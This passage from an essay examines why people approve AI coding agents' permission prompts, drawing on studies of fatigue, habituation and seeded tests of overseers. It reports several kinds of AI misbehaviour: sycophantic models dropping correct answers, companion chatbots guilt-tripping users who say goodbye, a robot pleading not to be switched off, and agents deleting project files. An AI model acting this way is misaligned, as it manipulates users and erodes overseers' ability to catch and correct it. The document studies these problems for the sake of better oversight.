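Tests from 2025 and 2026 often find the opposite fault, in which a model drops a correct answer because someone disagrees. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), models answer multiple-choice questions and then receive several rounds of messages insisting on a different answer. Six kinds of message add an argument, such as an appeal to evidence or emotion, and a seventh just repeats the claim, so it tests simple persistence. After sustained misleading messages, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered only about 27% of questions correctly on a demanding academic test.

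*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports conversations in which GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family, abandoned correct answers. To check whether the model had merely gone along with the user, the researchers asked the original question again after each conversation, without the persuasive messages, and counted a change only if the new answer had changed too. The equivalent check for a human overseer would be to ask them about an approved request the next day, when no agent is waiting for a reply.

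Agreeing too readily is called sycophancy. In *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, Ferrazzi and Smith cite research in *Science* on 11 AI models that were consulted about disputes and other personal matters. The models endorsed what users had done much more often than human advisers did, and users often preferred the more agreeable models. Ferrazzi and Smith also cite work by Anthropic suggesting that this preference can feed back into the models through training.

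How people challenge a model may partly explain why it defends its answer in some cases and gives way in others. The consultants often asked GPT-4 to explain or justify its answer, which invites a defence. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, every message names another answer and insists that it is correct, so the model is being pushed to agree. GPT-4's replies to the consultants also contained a lot of flattery, so a model can sound agreeable without changing its recommendation.

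Newer models may behave better or worse. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are all well behind the strongest models of late 2026, and developers have had time to work on both faults. The experiments show what can happen when someone challenges a model, but not how often a current agent would argue with an overseer who refused its request.

Both faults make it risky to rely on the agent's own account. Suppose the developer in the opening example doubts `python3 setup.py` and asks the agent whether the command is safe. A model that defends its position when challenged will list reasons to run it. A sycophantic model may say yes because it guesses that a developer with a release at five wants that answer. If the developer says instead that the command looks dangerous, the sycophantic model may agree at once, even if the command is harmless. Randazzo and his co-authors recommend checking a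 model's claims outside the conversation and having separate AI systems criticise its output.

### Chatbots that answer a goodbye

Some chatbots put pressure on people when they try to leave. Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and their makers profit when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. The chatbots answered about 37% of them with a manipulative message. Some messages made the user feel guilty for going so soon or suggested that the chatbot would suffer. Others hinted at something interesting the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or described the chatbot holding the user back. One app used none of these tactics, so a companion chatbot can evidently work without them.

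The researchers then tested similar messages in experiments with 3,300 American adults in total. The most effective messages increased people's activity after the goodbye up to 14-fold. The multiple is so large partly because people write very little after an ordinary goodbye, so a few extra messages can produce it.

The researchers traced participants' extra activity to curiosity and to anger at the pressure, not to enjoyment. An angry reply prolongs the exchange, but it is hardly giving in, since the person may be writing to complain. The tactics also made people more likely to say they felt manipulated and wanted to stop using the app.

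Saying goodbye to a chatbot is like refusing an agent's request, in that the person is trying to end the matter and the reply reopens it. The experiments show that the wording of the reply can keep people in a conversation they meant to leave. They don't show that guilt would make an overseer approve a dangerous action, which is a bigger step than sending a few extra messages.

### Do people feel they owe a machine anything?

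In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that people apply social rules to computers without meaning to. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Nass, Moon and Carney had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. Participants knew the computer had no feelings, but they rated it more kindly when they answered on that computer than when they answered on a different one or on paper, as if they were trying not to hurt it.

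That result has not held up for ordinary computers. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original study in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) and found no such politeness. She suggests that people may treat a technology socially only while it is new. If she is right, people might be polite to conversational agents for a few years and then stop as they get used to them. But the replication did not test systems that talk fluently, and fluent speech is a much stronger social cue than text on a 1990s screen.

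Robots seem to have more influence. Aike Horstmann and colleagues (2018) asked people to switch off a small humanoid robot after working with it. For 43 of them, the robot objected, saying it was afraid of the dark and begging to stay on. Thirteen left it on, and the others took about twice as long to switch it off as people who had heard no objection. Some of the 13 may have left it on because they thought they had a real choice or were curious about what it would do next, rather than because they felt sorry for it.

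*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), by Derek Cormier and colleagues, comes closest to the mix of tedium and pressure that matters in approving AI requests. Participants renamed computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes. They were free to stop, but whenever someone tried to quit, either a human experimenter or a small robot urged them to continue. With the human, 86% continued to the end, compared with 46% with the robot. Only 27 people took part, so both percentages are very uncertain, but they suggest that a machine can keep people at a task they want to abandon, though less effectively than a person can.

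In that experiment and in Horstmann's, the machine was in the room with the participant and spoke. Most approval prompts involve neither a machine in the room nor speech, and no experiment described here tested whether people approve an agent's requests out of politeness. There is therefore better evidence that people give in to prompts because of delay and repetition than because they feel obliged to the agent.

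Social pressure can still reach an overseer through the people around the agent. If a colleague is waiting for the agent's result, refusing the request delays that colleague, who may want to know why. The overseer is then in much the same position as the students with the phones, even though the request came from a machine.

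## What people do at the approval prompts of AI agents

Much of the field data on approval prompts comes from Claude Code, because Anthropic can count how its users respond. Anthropic's first account of 2026, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users approved 93% of prompts. By August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

Refusals had therefore fallen from about seven in every 100 prompts to three. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer requests worth refusing. The people answering prompts may also have changed, because the first account introduced an automated alternative, and those who most disliked prompts could switch to it. Anthropic gives no breakdown that would separate these explanations.

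Claude Code can also show the user a plan for a whole task before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic takes the contrast with individual commands as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. That may be right, but plans also come up less often than commands, they are written in ordinary language, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for changes. A larger share of plans may also deserve to be rejected.

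Developers seem to pay more attention to whether an agent is doing the right work than to whether each step is dangerous. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The first three problems are easy to spot in a plan, but usually not in a single command.

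### What an approval rate of 97% could mean

An approval rate combines two things, how people treat requests they should allow and how they treat requests they should refuse. If b is the base rate, then

approval rate = (1 − b) × share of safe requests approved + b × share of unsafe requests approved.

Neither of Anthropic's accounts gives b, and without it we can't tell whether the 97% approval rate reflects excellent or useless oversight. The table shows how many bad requests could get through if users refuse 30 of 1,000 prompts.

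| Requests users ought to refuse | Fewest that get through | Most that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 100 | 70 | 100 |

Users who refuse 30 of 1,000 requests could catch a single bad one. If 100 are bad, they will approve at least 70 of them.

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where half of the requests were unsafe, volunteers with the shortest prompt approved 91.7% of the safe ones and 55.0% of the unsafe ones, or 73.3% overall. If only one request in 100 had been unsafe and they had judged each kind exactly as before, the overall rate would have been

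0.99 × 91.7% + 0.01 × 55.0% = 91.3%.

The overall rate rises by 18 points although nobody's judgement has changed.

### Ways to stop the prompts

The 97% also excludes actions that users had arranged not to be asked about. They can arrange this with a standing rule, which allows, refuses or requires a prompt for a whole class of actions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

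Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python script can do almost anything the user can. A developer with such a rule for `python3` would never have seen the fortieth prompt in the opening example.

Other users turn prompts off as they work. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have, at least once, clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that bypasses permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

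One click on "don't ask again" can approve far more than the request on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a prompt from Codex. The user had asked Codex to replace a word in one file, and the prompt offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. If the user accepted, Codex could later use the same command to alter other files without asking again.

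Avoiding prompts may be a sensible decision when an agent runs in a disposable environment with no access to anything valuable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the sessions in which prompts were bypassed ran in such an environment.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's usage data from February 2026, in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and more experienced users gave it more autonomy. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may therefore still oversee the agent by watching it work instead of answering prompts.

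*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested a new permission system on 16 people and first asked about their habits. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The 13 probably include people who do this only sometimes, because the question asked how often they chose "Always Allow" "simply to get the prompt to stop appearing", with answers from "never" to "always". The question also named the motive instead of letting participants give their own.

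The same people were more cautious under observation, choosing "Always Allow" in only 13.3% of their decisions when they used a conventional prompt during the study with a researcher on a video call. Li and colleagues also described four situations in which an "Always Allow" click later let an agent do something the user had not intended. Most participants had not expected any of these outcomes, and their median concern was 5 out of 5. People who click to silence a prompt may therefore have little idea how much they have approved.

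### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic ran an experiment to find out what people do when they should refuse a prompt. It recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they knew as a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the experiment, not on their own projects, and answered its prompts as they came up. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

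Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic then compared how the testers and its classifier handled the same commands. The classifier is an AI model that checks each action and blocks the ones it judges too risky.

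The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
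| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers would have added little as a second check behind the classifier. They refused only six of the 116 commands that it missed, about 5%, so adding them would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that the classifier missed may also have been harder for people to recognise, although six refusals are too few to be sure.

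### How little of the failure fatigue explains

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's performance stayed the same.

The fall in testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands, from 17% to 5%, may well be strong evidence of fatigue. But testers were already approving about 83% of these commands at the start. If they had kept refusing at the early rate, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, so the decline accounts for about 36 of the 910 dangerous approvals, or 4%.

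Even that small share may be too high. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so those who saw it late were different people from those who saw it early. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so unless the researchers chose at random when to show the command, the testers who saw it late may have included unusually many fast clickers. Anthropic does not say how it chose the timing.

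By these figures, even a break that fully restored an overseer would raise their detection rate only from about 5% to about 17%, and they would still approve roughly five out of six dangerous commands.

Habituation is harder to rule out than fatigue because people can acquire it from other dialogs. Many testers may have stopped reading such prompts long before the study if they had used coding agents or clicked through years of other warnings. To separate habituation from other causes, the researchers would have needed testers who had never seen an approval prompt, or a record of where people looked.

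People do much better when they know that some requests are bad. Students in the app store experiment, who knew which permissions to reject, turned down 87% of the forbidden apps at the start. Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the least informative prompt. In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants judged 18 actions and refused about 60% of the seven that went beyond their instructions. At least a third of the requests were bad in all three studies. By contrast, Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt in a whole session and had no particular reason to expect it.

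These studies used different tasks, and some bad requests were much easier to recognise than others, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But the large gap between 17% and the other figures suggests that most of Anthropic's testers weren't checking for danger at all, whether they were fresh or tired.

### A test with nothing at stake

A tester may have understood a command that would be dangerous elsewhere and still approved it, because deleting everything in someone else's temporary environment does little damage. Testers also had no deadline, no colleagues to answer to and no files of their own to lose. Developers working on a project they care about would probably refuse such commands more than 13.6% of the time.

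Other features of the study should have made people more careful than usual. They knew someone was evaluating them, and Anthropic describes them as professional testers. Anthropic also considered the commands "clearly dangerous", unlike `python3 setup.py`. The published results don't show whether these influences outweigh the lack of anything at stake.

The account also omits how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that figure, it is hard to know how much judgement went into the 143 refusals, since a person who refuses prompts at random will occasionally stop a dangerous one. After 50 prompts, the testers refused about 5% of clearly dangerous prompts, hardly more than the 3% of all prompts that ordinary Claude Code users refuse. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the testers were checking very little by then.

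Anthropic had an interest in the result. It published the experiment on 7 August 2026, a week before making the classifier the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. The change makes the product more useful by letting the agent work longer without stopping, and a low score for human reviewers helps justify the change. Anthropic also designed the study, chose the dangerous commands and built the classifier it compared with people.

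Simon Willison, an independent software developer who often writes about AI agent security, found the main conclusion easy to believe. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic checks are better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that its models now resist instructions hidden in web pages and files.

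Anthropic had been more cautious a few months earlier, when its first account said that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The experiment suggests that few people do this, but it doesn't contradict the earlier statement, because the 13.6% is an average and a minority of careful reviewers could do far better.

### What developers say they do

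Surveys give a more flattering picture. Salerno and colleagues followed their 18 interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| What practitioners said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
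| They refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time | 22.4% |

Salerno and colleagues think the survey probably underestimates the share of people who have become less careful, because respondents were describing their own behaviour. Other answers in the survey also suggest this. Asked a more general question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, yet fewer than half said they read the requests carefully.

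Skimming can be a reasonable way to divide attention. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they check requests more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain more privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Some (31.8%) look only at the part that matters most to them, such as the file name. This works if dangerous requests look dangerous at a glance, but most testers approved Anthropic's commands, which were supposed to look that way.

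Many practitioners also named things they would never allow, including access to sensitive data (61.7%) and running commands with full administrator rights (56.1%). But overseers can enforce such limits only if they notice the requests that cross them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 21% of developers said they often approved, without close review, requests to read passwords or other sensitive files. That was the lowest figure among the seven kinds of action in the survey, and the highest was 36%, for access to the internet or connected services.

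Of Wu's respondents, 64% often approved at least one of the seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that code is easier to check because the developer can see each changed line and come back to it later. At an approval prompt, the developer has to predict what an action will do, usually in the middle of other work.

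Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more problems and answer more prompts. Awareness plausibly does too little to overcome whatever else makes people click, and it is very unlikely to make them careless.

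These answers are limited evidence of poor oversight. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible, and they treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. They also discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 responses they received, mostly because people had finished too quickly to have answered properly.

Careful checking can fail too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a mistake that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a mistake that passed them. Participants readily found the mistakes that caused a visible failure. They often missed the others while feeling very confident, because they ran only general checks, never tried the case that would have exposed the mistake, or misread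 evidence of it. An overseer who reads every request may therefore still approve dangerous ones.

### When agents damage files

Another way to study approvals is to start from accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe incidents that harmed someone, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet caused damage.

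The researchers first labelled the causes of 100 reports by hand. They then had an AI agent label all 290, reviewed its output and refined their definitions. A report could have several causes. User review was a cause in 105 reports (36%), mistakes by the AI model in 168, and failures in the software around it in 218.

Of those 105 reports, 80 involved automatic approval, in which the user had told the tool to go ahead without asking, and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information to judge the request, such as `python3 setup.py`. Some reports involved both.

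Automatic approval was more than twice as common in these reports as an uninformative prompt. This fits the evidence from Claude Code that many users arrange not to be asked. The researchers think users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session, and they connect this choice with decision fatigue. That is an interpretation of the reports, and some users may have switched prompts off on their first day, before they could get tired of them.

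In some cases the tool pushed people towards less protection. Some tools run commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files a program can reach. When a command fails there, they ask the user for permission to run it outside. Repeated requests of this kind lead users to turn the sandbox off altogether. A user of Cursor, another coding tool, turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

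The counts can't show how often approvals go wrong, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without a report. People are also more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a small mistake they could undo. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users report software problems to developers. Someone who read a command, suspected it was dangerous and approved it anyway might not want to admit it there. The researchers had no separate label for such cases, so any that did occur would be hard to find in the totals.

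### Approving something despite doubts

These sources all describe people who don't read prompts, can't understand them or arrange not to see them. They contain far less evidence that people give in to requests they have read and doubt.

Anthropic's experiment could hardly have led testers to approve a command under the pressure of repeated requests. The researchers replaced only one prompt in each session, so no tester who refused the dangerous command faced it again. A tester in a hurry might still have approved a command they doubted.

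The closest evidence of people giving in, among the newer surveys, is about code. Half of Wu's respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. They approved it to avoid more work, which is how giving in happens. But not fully understanding code is different from thinking it is wrong, and a developer can reject code after the agent has written it, whereas a command may do damage as soon as it runs.

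Developers were somewhat more likely to approve code without close review if they found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding to handle (a correlation of 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match) or felt more pressure to keep up with other people (0.21). Both correlations are weak, and neither shows which came first. Wu and colleagues leave the reasons for these approvals to future research.

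In interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues asked 12 regular users of AI to recall times when they had accepted its output without checking it carefully. The users' reasons included lack of time, low stakes and a run of earlier successes. One said, "I know I am doing it. I know it is not good," and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Asking people why they approved something will therefore produce useful answers from only some of them, because others will be guessing.

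One of Salerno's interviewees, with three hours to deliver some work, said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another complained that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to save time.

In these accounts, people feel the pressure before they read the request, so they never get as far as doubting it. This could also explain why giving in is so hard to find. Reading a prompt is worth the effort only if it might change the answer. A developer who has a release at five and has already decided that refusing would take too long will approve whatever the prompt contains, so they skip reading it to save a few seconds. The log would show a quick approval, and the developer would truthfully say in a survey that they don't read prompts, just as someone approving out of habit would. Some apparent habituation may therefore have begun as giving in, among people who learned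 that refusing was impractical and then stopped looking for reasons to refuse.

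## Telling agreement from exhaustion

An approval log can't show whether an overseer agreed, gave in or stopped reading, and a checklist shows little more. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) points out that an auditor can confirm that a stop button and a training course exist without learning whether overseers catch anything. Auditors can instead watch overseers at work and count the bad outputs they detect, but this takes expertise and money, and the result may not apply to another workplace. Organisations can also use several cheaper measures, each of which can mislead.

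### How long the decision took

A developer who approves an unfamiliar 300-line script after one second has not read it. Decision time shows little else, because someone who knows a command well may approve it quickly, and someone who gives in may hesitate for a minute first. The time needed for a proper review also varies by task. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) notes that checking whether a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest looking for patterns, such as review times that stay the same when requests get more complicated.

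Faster decisions are not always worse. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), 22 airport security screeners inspected X-ray images of luggage for up to an hour, instead of the usual 20 minutes. They sped up over the hour, but they missed more test items only when they had many bags to inspect.

Slower decisions are not always better. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because the code waited longer in a queue.

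Reviewers commented on the code 22% less often as they gained experience, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of habituation. But reviewers have less to comment on when they approve code, so comments could fall even if everyone read as closely as before. The agents may also have improved. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

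### Refusals early and late in a session

An overseer who refuses less often as a session goes on may be tired, but other conditions change too. The agent may move from reading files to running commands, and the overseer's deadline gets closer. Even among similar requests, the refusal rate doesn't show whether the overseer has become worse at recognising danger or just less willing to refuse.

Signal detection theory separates agreement from exhaustion. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI outputs. The theory assumes that every request gives the overseer an impression of danger, weak or strong. Dangerous requests make a stronger impression on average, but some safe requests look alarming and some dangerous ones look routine. Plotting how often each strength of impression occurs, for safe and dangerous requests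 separately, gives two overlapping bell curves. The overseer refuses whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold.

Two percentages are enough to estimate both the overlap and the threshold. H is the share of dangerous requests the overseer refuses, and F is the share of safe ones. The function z turns each percentage into a distance along a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then

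d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. When it is zero, the overseer can't tell dangerous requests from safe ones. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the peaks. The higher it is, the stronger the impression the overseer needs before refusing.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, H fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts, but Anthropic did not publish F. The table uses assumed values.

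| | H | F (assumed) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Late, if refusals of safe requests also fall | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| Late, if refusals of safe requests stay the same | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |

If F falls to 0.5%, the testers could still tell dangerous commands from safe ones as well as before, but had become much less willing to refuse. If F stays at 3%, they had almost lost the ability to tell them apart. (In that case c rises only because the midpoint moves when the peaks draw together.)

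The overall refusal rate would be misleading here. If one request in 100 is dangerous, the rate falls from 3.1% to 0.5% when sensitivity is intact, but only to 3.0% when sensitivity has collapsed. An organisation that watched for falling refusals would miss the loss of sensitivity.

Both patterns are plausible. In a laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, described by Buser and colleagues, professional screeners found fewer prohibited items after the first hour but also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests a higher threshold for flagging an item. Sensitivity can also fall, from tiredness or other causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poor interfaces, too little time and gaps in training among the obstacles to noticing a problem.

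The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 screeners to report suspicious items more readily. The screeners' d′ fell, although their ability had presumably not changed. A version of the measure that lets the curve for dangerous bags be wider stayed constant, probably because some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others. The same must be true of dangerous commands. If the curves in the example had the widths that fitted those screeners, F would have to fall to about 0.12%, not 0.5%, to show that only the threshold had moved.

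### Why a higher threshold doesn't reveal the motive

An overseer may refuse less because they have come to think danger is rare or because refusing has become too much trouble. Suppose they want to keep their expected losses as low as possible. They should refuse when their impression is at least k times as likely to come from a dangerous request as from a safe one, where

k = ((1 − b) / b) × (R / L)

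Here b is the overseer's estimate of the base rate of dangerous requests, R is what they lose by refusing a safe request, and L is what they lose by approving a dangerous one. In the example with constant sensitivity, k rises from about 3.7 to 7.1. The overseer would behave this way if they thought dangerous requests had become about half as common, or if refusing a safe request now lost them about twice as much. H and F would be the same in either case.

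Managers can also make refusing harder. EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In such an office, a low number of overrides would be weak evidence that the advisers agreed with the algorithm.

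To tell whether reviewers approve requests because they are giving in or because they believe danger is rare, an organisation has to change how hard it is to refuse while keeping the danger the same.

### Requests that come back

Refusals can be counted separately for the first, second and later times the agent makes the same request. If an overseer refuses a request twice and approves it unchanged the third time, they may have given in, or they may have reconsidered. They probably haven't just decided that danger is rare, since the request is no safer than before.

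An organisation could test whether overseers are agreeing or just worn down by telling a randomly chosen half of them that a second refusal will be final. It would have to keep that promise. Both groups would face equally risky requests, so if the group with the promise approved fewer repeated requests, some overseers in the other group must have been approving them to stop the requests.

A count of repeated requests can mislead when an agent rewords a refused command, because the reworded command appears in the log as a new request. Someone has to match requests by what they would do if approved. The approval rate can also fall with each round even while the pressure on each person grows, because the most compliant people approve early and those still refusing at the fourth request are unusually stubborn.

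### False bombs in real luggage

A seeded test request is a harmless request made to look dangerous and mixed in with real ones to see whether the overseer refuses it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests as evidence that human approval works, with the test action blocked before it can do anything. Airports have long used a similar method called threat image projection. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, usually 1–4% of them. A screener who reports the item learns immediately that it was a test, then inspects the bag again without the added image.

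Threat image projection is meant to measure how well screeners detect threats, and to improve their detection by making targets less rare and giving feedback. The evidence that it measures detection is better than the evidence that it improves it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Scores rose, but the screeners may have learned to recognise the images, and the study had no comparison group without tests.

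The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners found these in 79% of 1,184 attempts. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, so the scores reflect a useful skill. But the scores overstate how well screeners find real items, because screeners detected a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones.

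Tests that look fake or are too easy can inflate detection scores. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 test images, and about a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on a small purse. The same researchers later measured the effect of the flaws in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025). Detection would have been only about one percentage point lower without the flaws, but it was about ten points lower when they left out images of uncluttered bags. Tests that are too easy therefore distort the scores more than tests that look fake. In a test of approval prompts, a command to erase the whole disk would be easy to catch, while `python3 setup.py` would be hard to catch if the script were harmful.

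The airport's data also didn't separate false alarms from bags rightly rejected for containing too much liquid, for example, so the researchers couldn't calculate d′. An organisation testing overseers could avoid this problem by also tracking requests it knows are safe.

None of this distinguishes giving in from habituation, because an overseer normally sees each test only once. Repeating a test request after an overseer refuses it would distinguish them, but it would also deliberately put pressure on staff, so an organisation would need a good reason to do it.

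### Objections to testing overseers in secret

Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend planting known errors in an agent's output, acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the results in performance reviews. Overseers who distrust their employer may then be more afraid to refuse requests, which could defeat the purpose of the monitoring. The tests don't have to be completely secret, though. The airport screeners knew that they were being tested, but not which bags contained a test.

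Penalties based on a few tests would also be unfair. Someone who catches 80% of dangerous requests will score between 13 and 19 on a set of 20 tests about 95% of the time. Buser and colleagues found that a score reliable enough to affect an individual's job (a reliability of 0.8) took 214 tests on average. If approval prompts are similar to X-rays in this respect, an overseer who answered 50 prompts a day, 3% of them tests, would need nearly seven months to reach that number. An organisation can measure its overseers as a group much sooner, and a group result is enough to show that the approval process is failing.

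Tests also add work. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, the developer in the opening example would see about one test in an afternoon of forty prompts. This adds little work if the tool reveals the test as soon as the developer answers. Otherwise, a careful developer might spend half an hour finding out why the agent wanted to delete a database.

Overseers may also learn to recognise the tests. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, but the average score still rose to around 90%, which made it harder to tell good screeners from very good ones. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the images that almost everyone detects and still sending real items through security. They also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no test item. A developer who had already seen the day's test could relax in the same way.

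People adapt to whatever their employer measures. An overseer judged only on tests could pass by refusing every unusual request, and one judged on decision time could wait ten seconds before clicking. Scoring refusals of safe requests as well would deal with the first problem.

### Asking for the reason

An overseer who cannot say what a command would have done probably didn't read it. An overseer's explanation also shows whether they believed danger was rare ("these are always fine") or gave in ("I didn't like it, but I had no time to argue"). Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking at important moments what assumption an approval rests on.

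The reasons employees give for approving a request can be as unreliable as the reasons doctors pick when they override drug alerts. An employee who approved something despite doubts has a motive to say it looked safe. Employees are more likely to answer honestly if their answers are anonymous and nobody can use them for discipline.

Asking reviewers for their reasons can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to log every override of an AI decision and the reasons for it. If reviewers have to write reasons when they refuse but not when they approve, refusing takes longer. Asking about a random sample of approvals and refusals would avoid this.

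### A second look after rest

The organisation can show the overseer the same request again the next day, or give it to a colleague. If the overseer then refuses what they approved at six the evening before, the circumstances that evening probably affected the decision.

An overseer who approves a request and refuses it the next morning may have given in to pressure rather than tiredness. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, reports that breaks generally help in attention tasks. But Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) gave some screeners a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of an hour-long task and found that they detected threats no better than those who worked straight through. The next morning there is also no deadline and refusing no longer delays anything, so an overseer who gave in to pressure would refuse then even if they had never been tired. To separate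 pressure from tiredness, the organisation could ask some overseers to judge the request again immediately, with nothing depending on the answer, and others to judge it after a night's rest.

Whoever reviews a request a second time should not know the first decision, because people like to be consistent and colleagues may defer to each other. The sample should include refused requests as well as approved ones. Some disagreement between the two reviews is normal, so the useful comparison is how often they disagree on approvals from early and late in a session, or on first requests and repeated ones.

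The reviewer can also be an AI model. Anthropic used a model to re-grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users had approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This kind of review can find bad approvals, but it can't show why users gave them.

Each state of mind should leave a different pattern across these measures:

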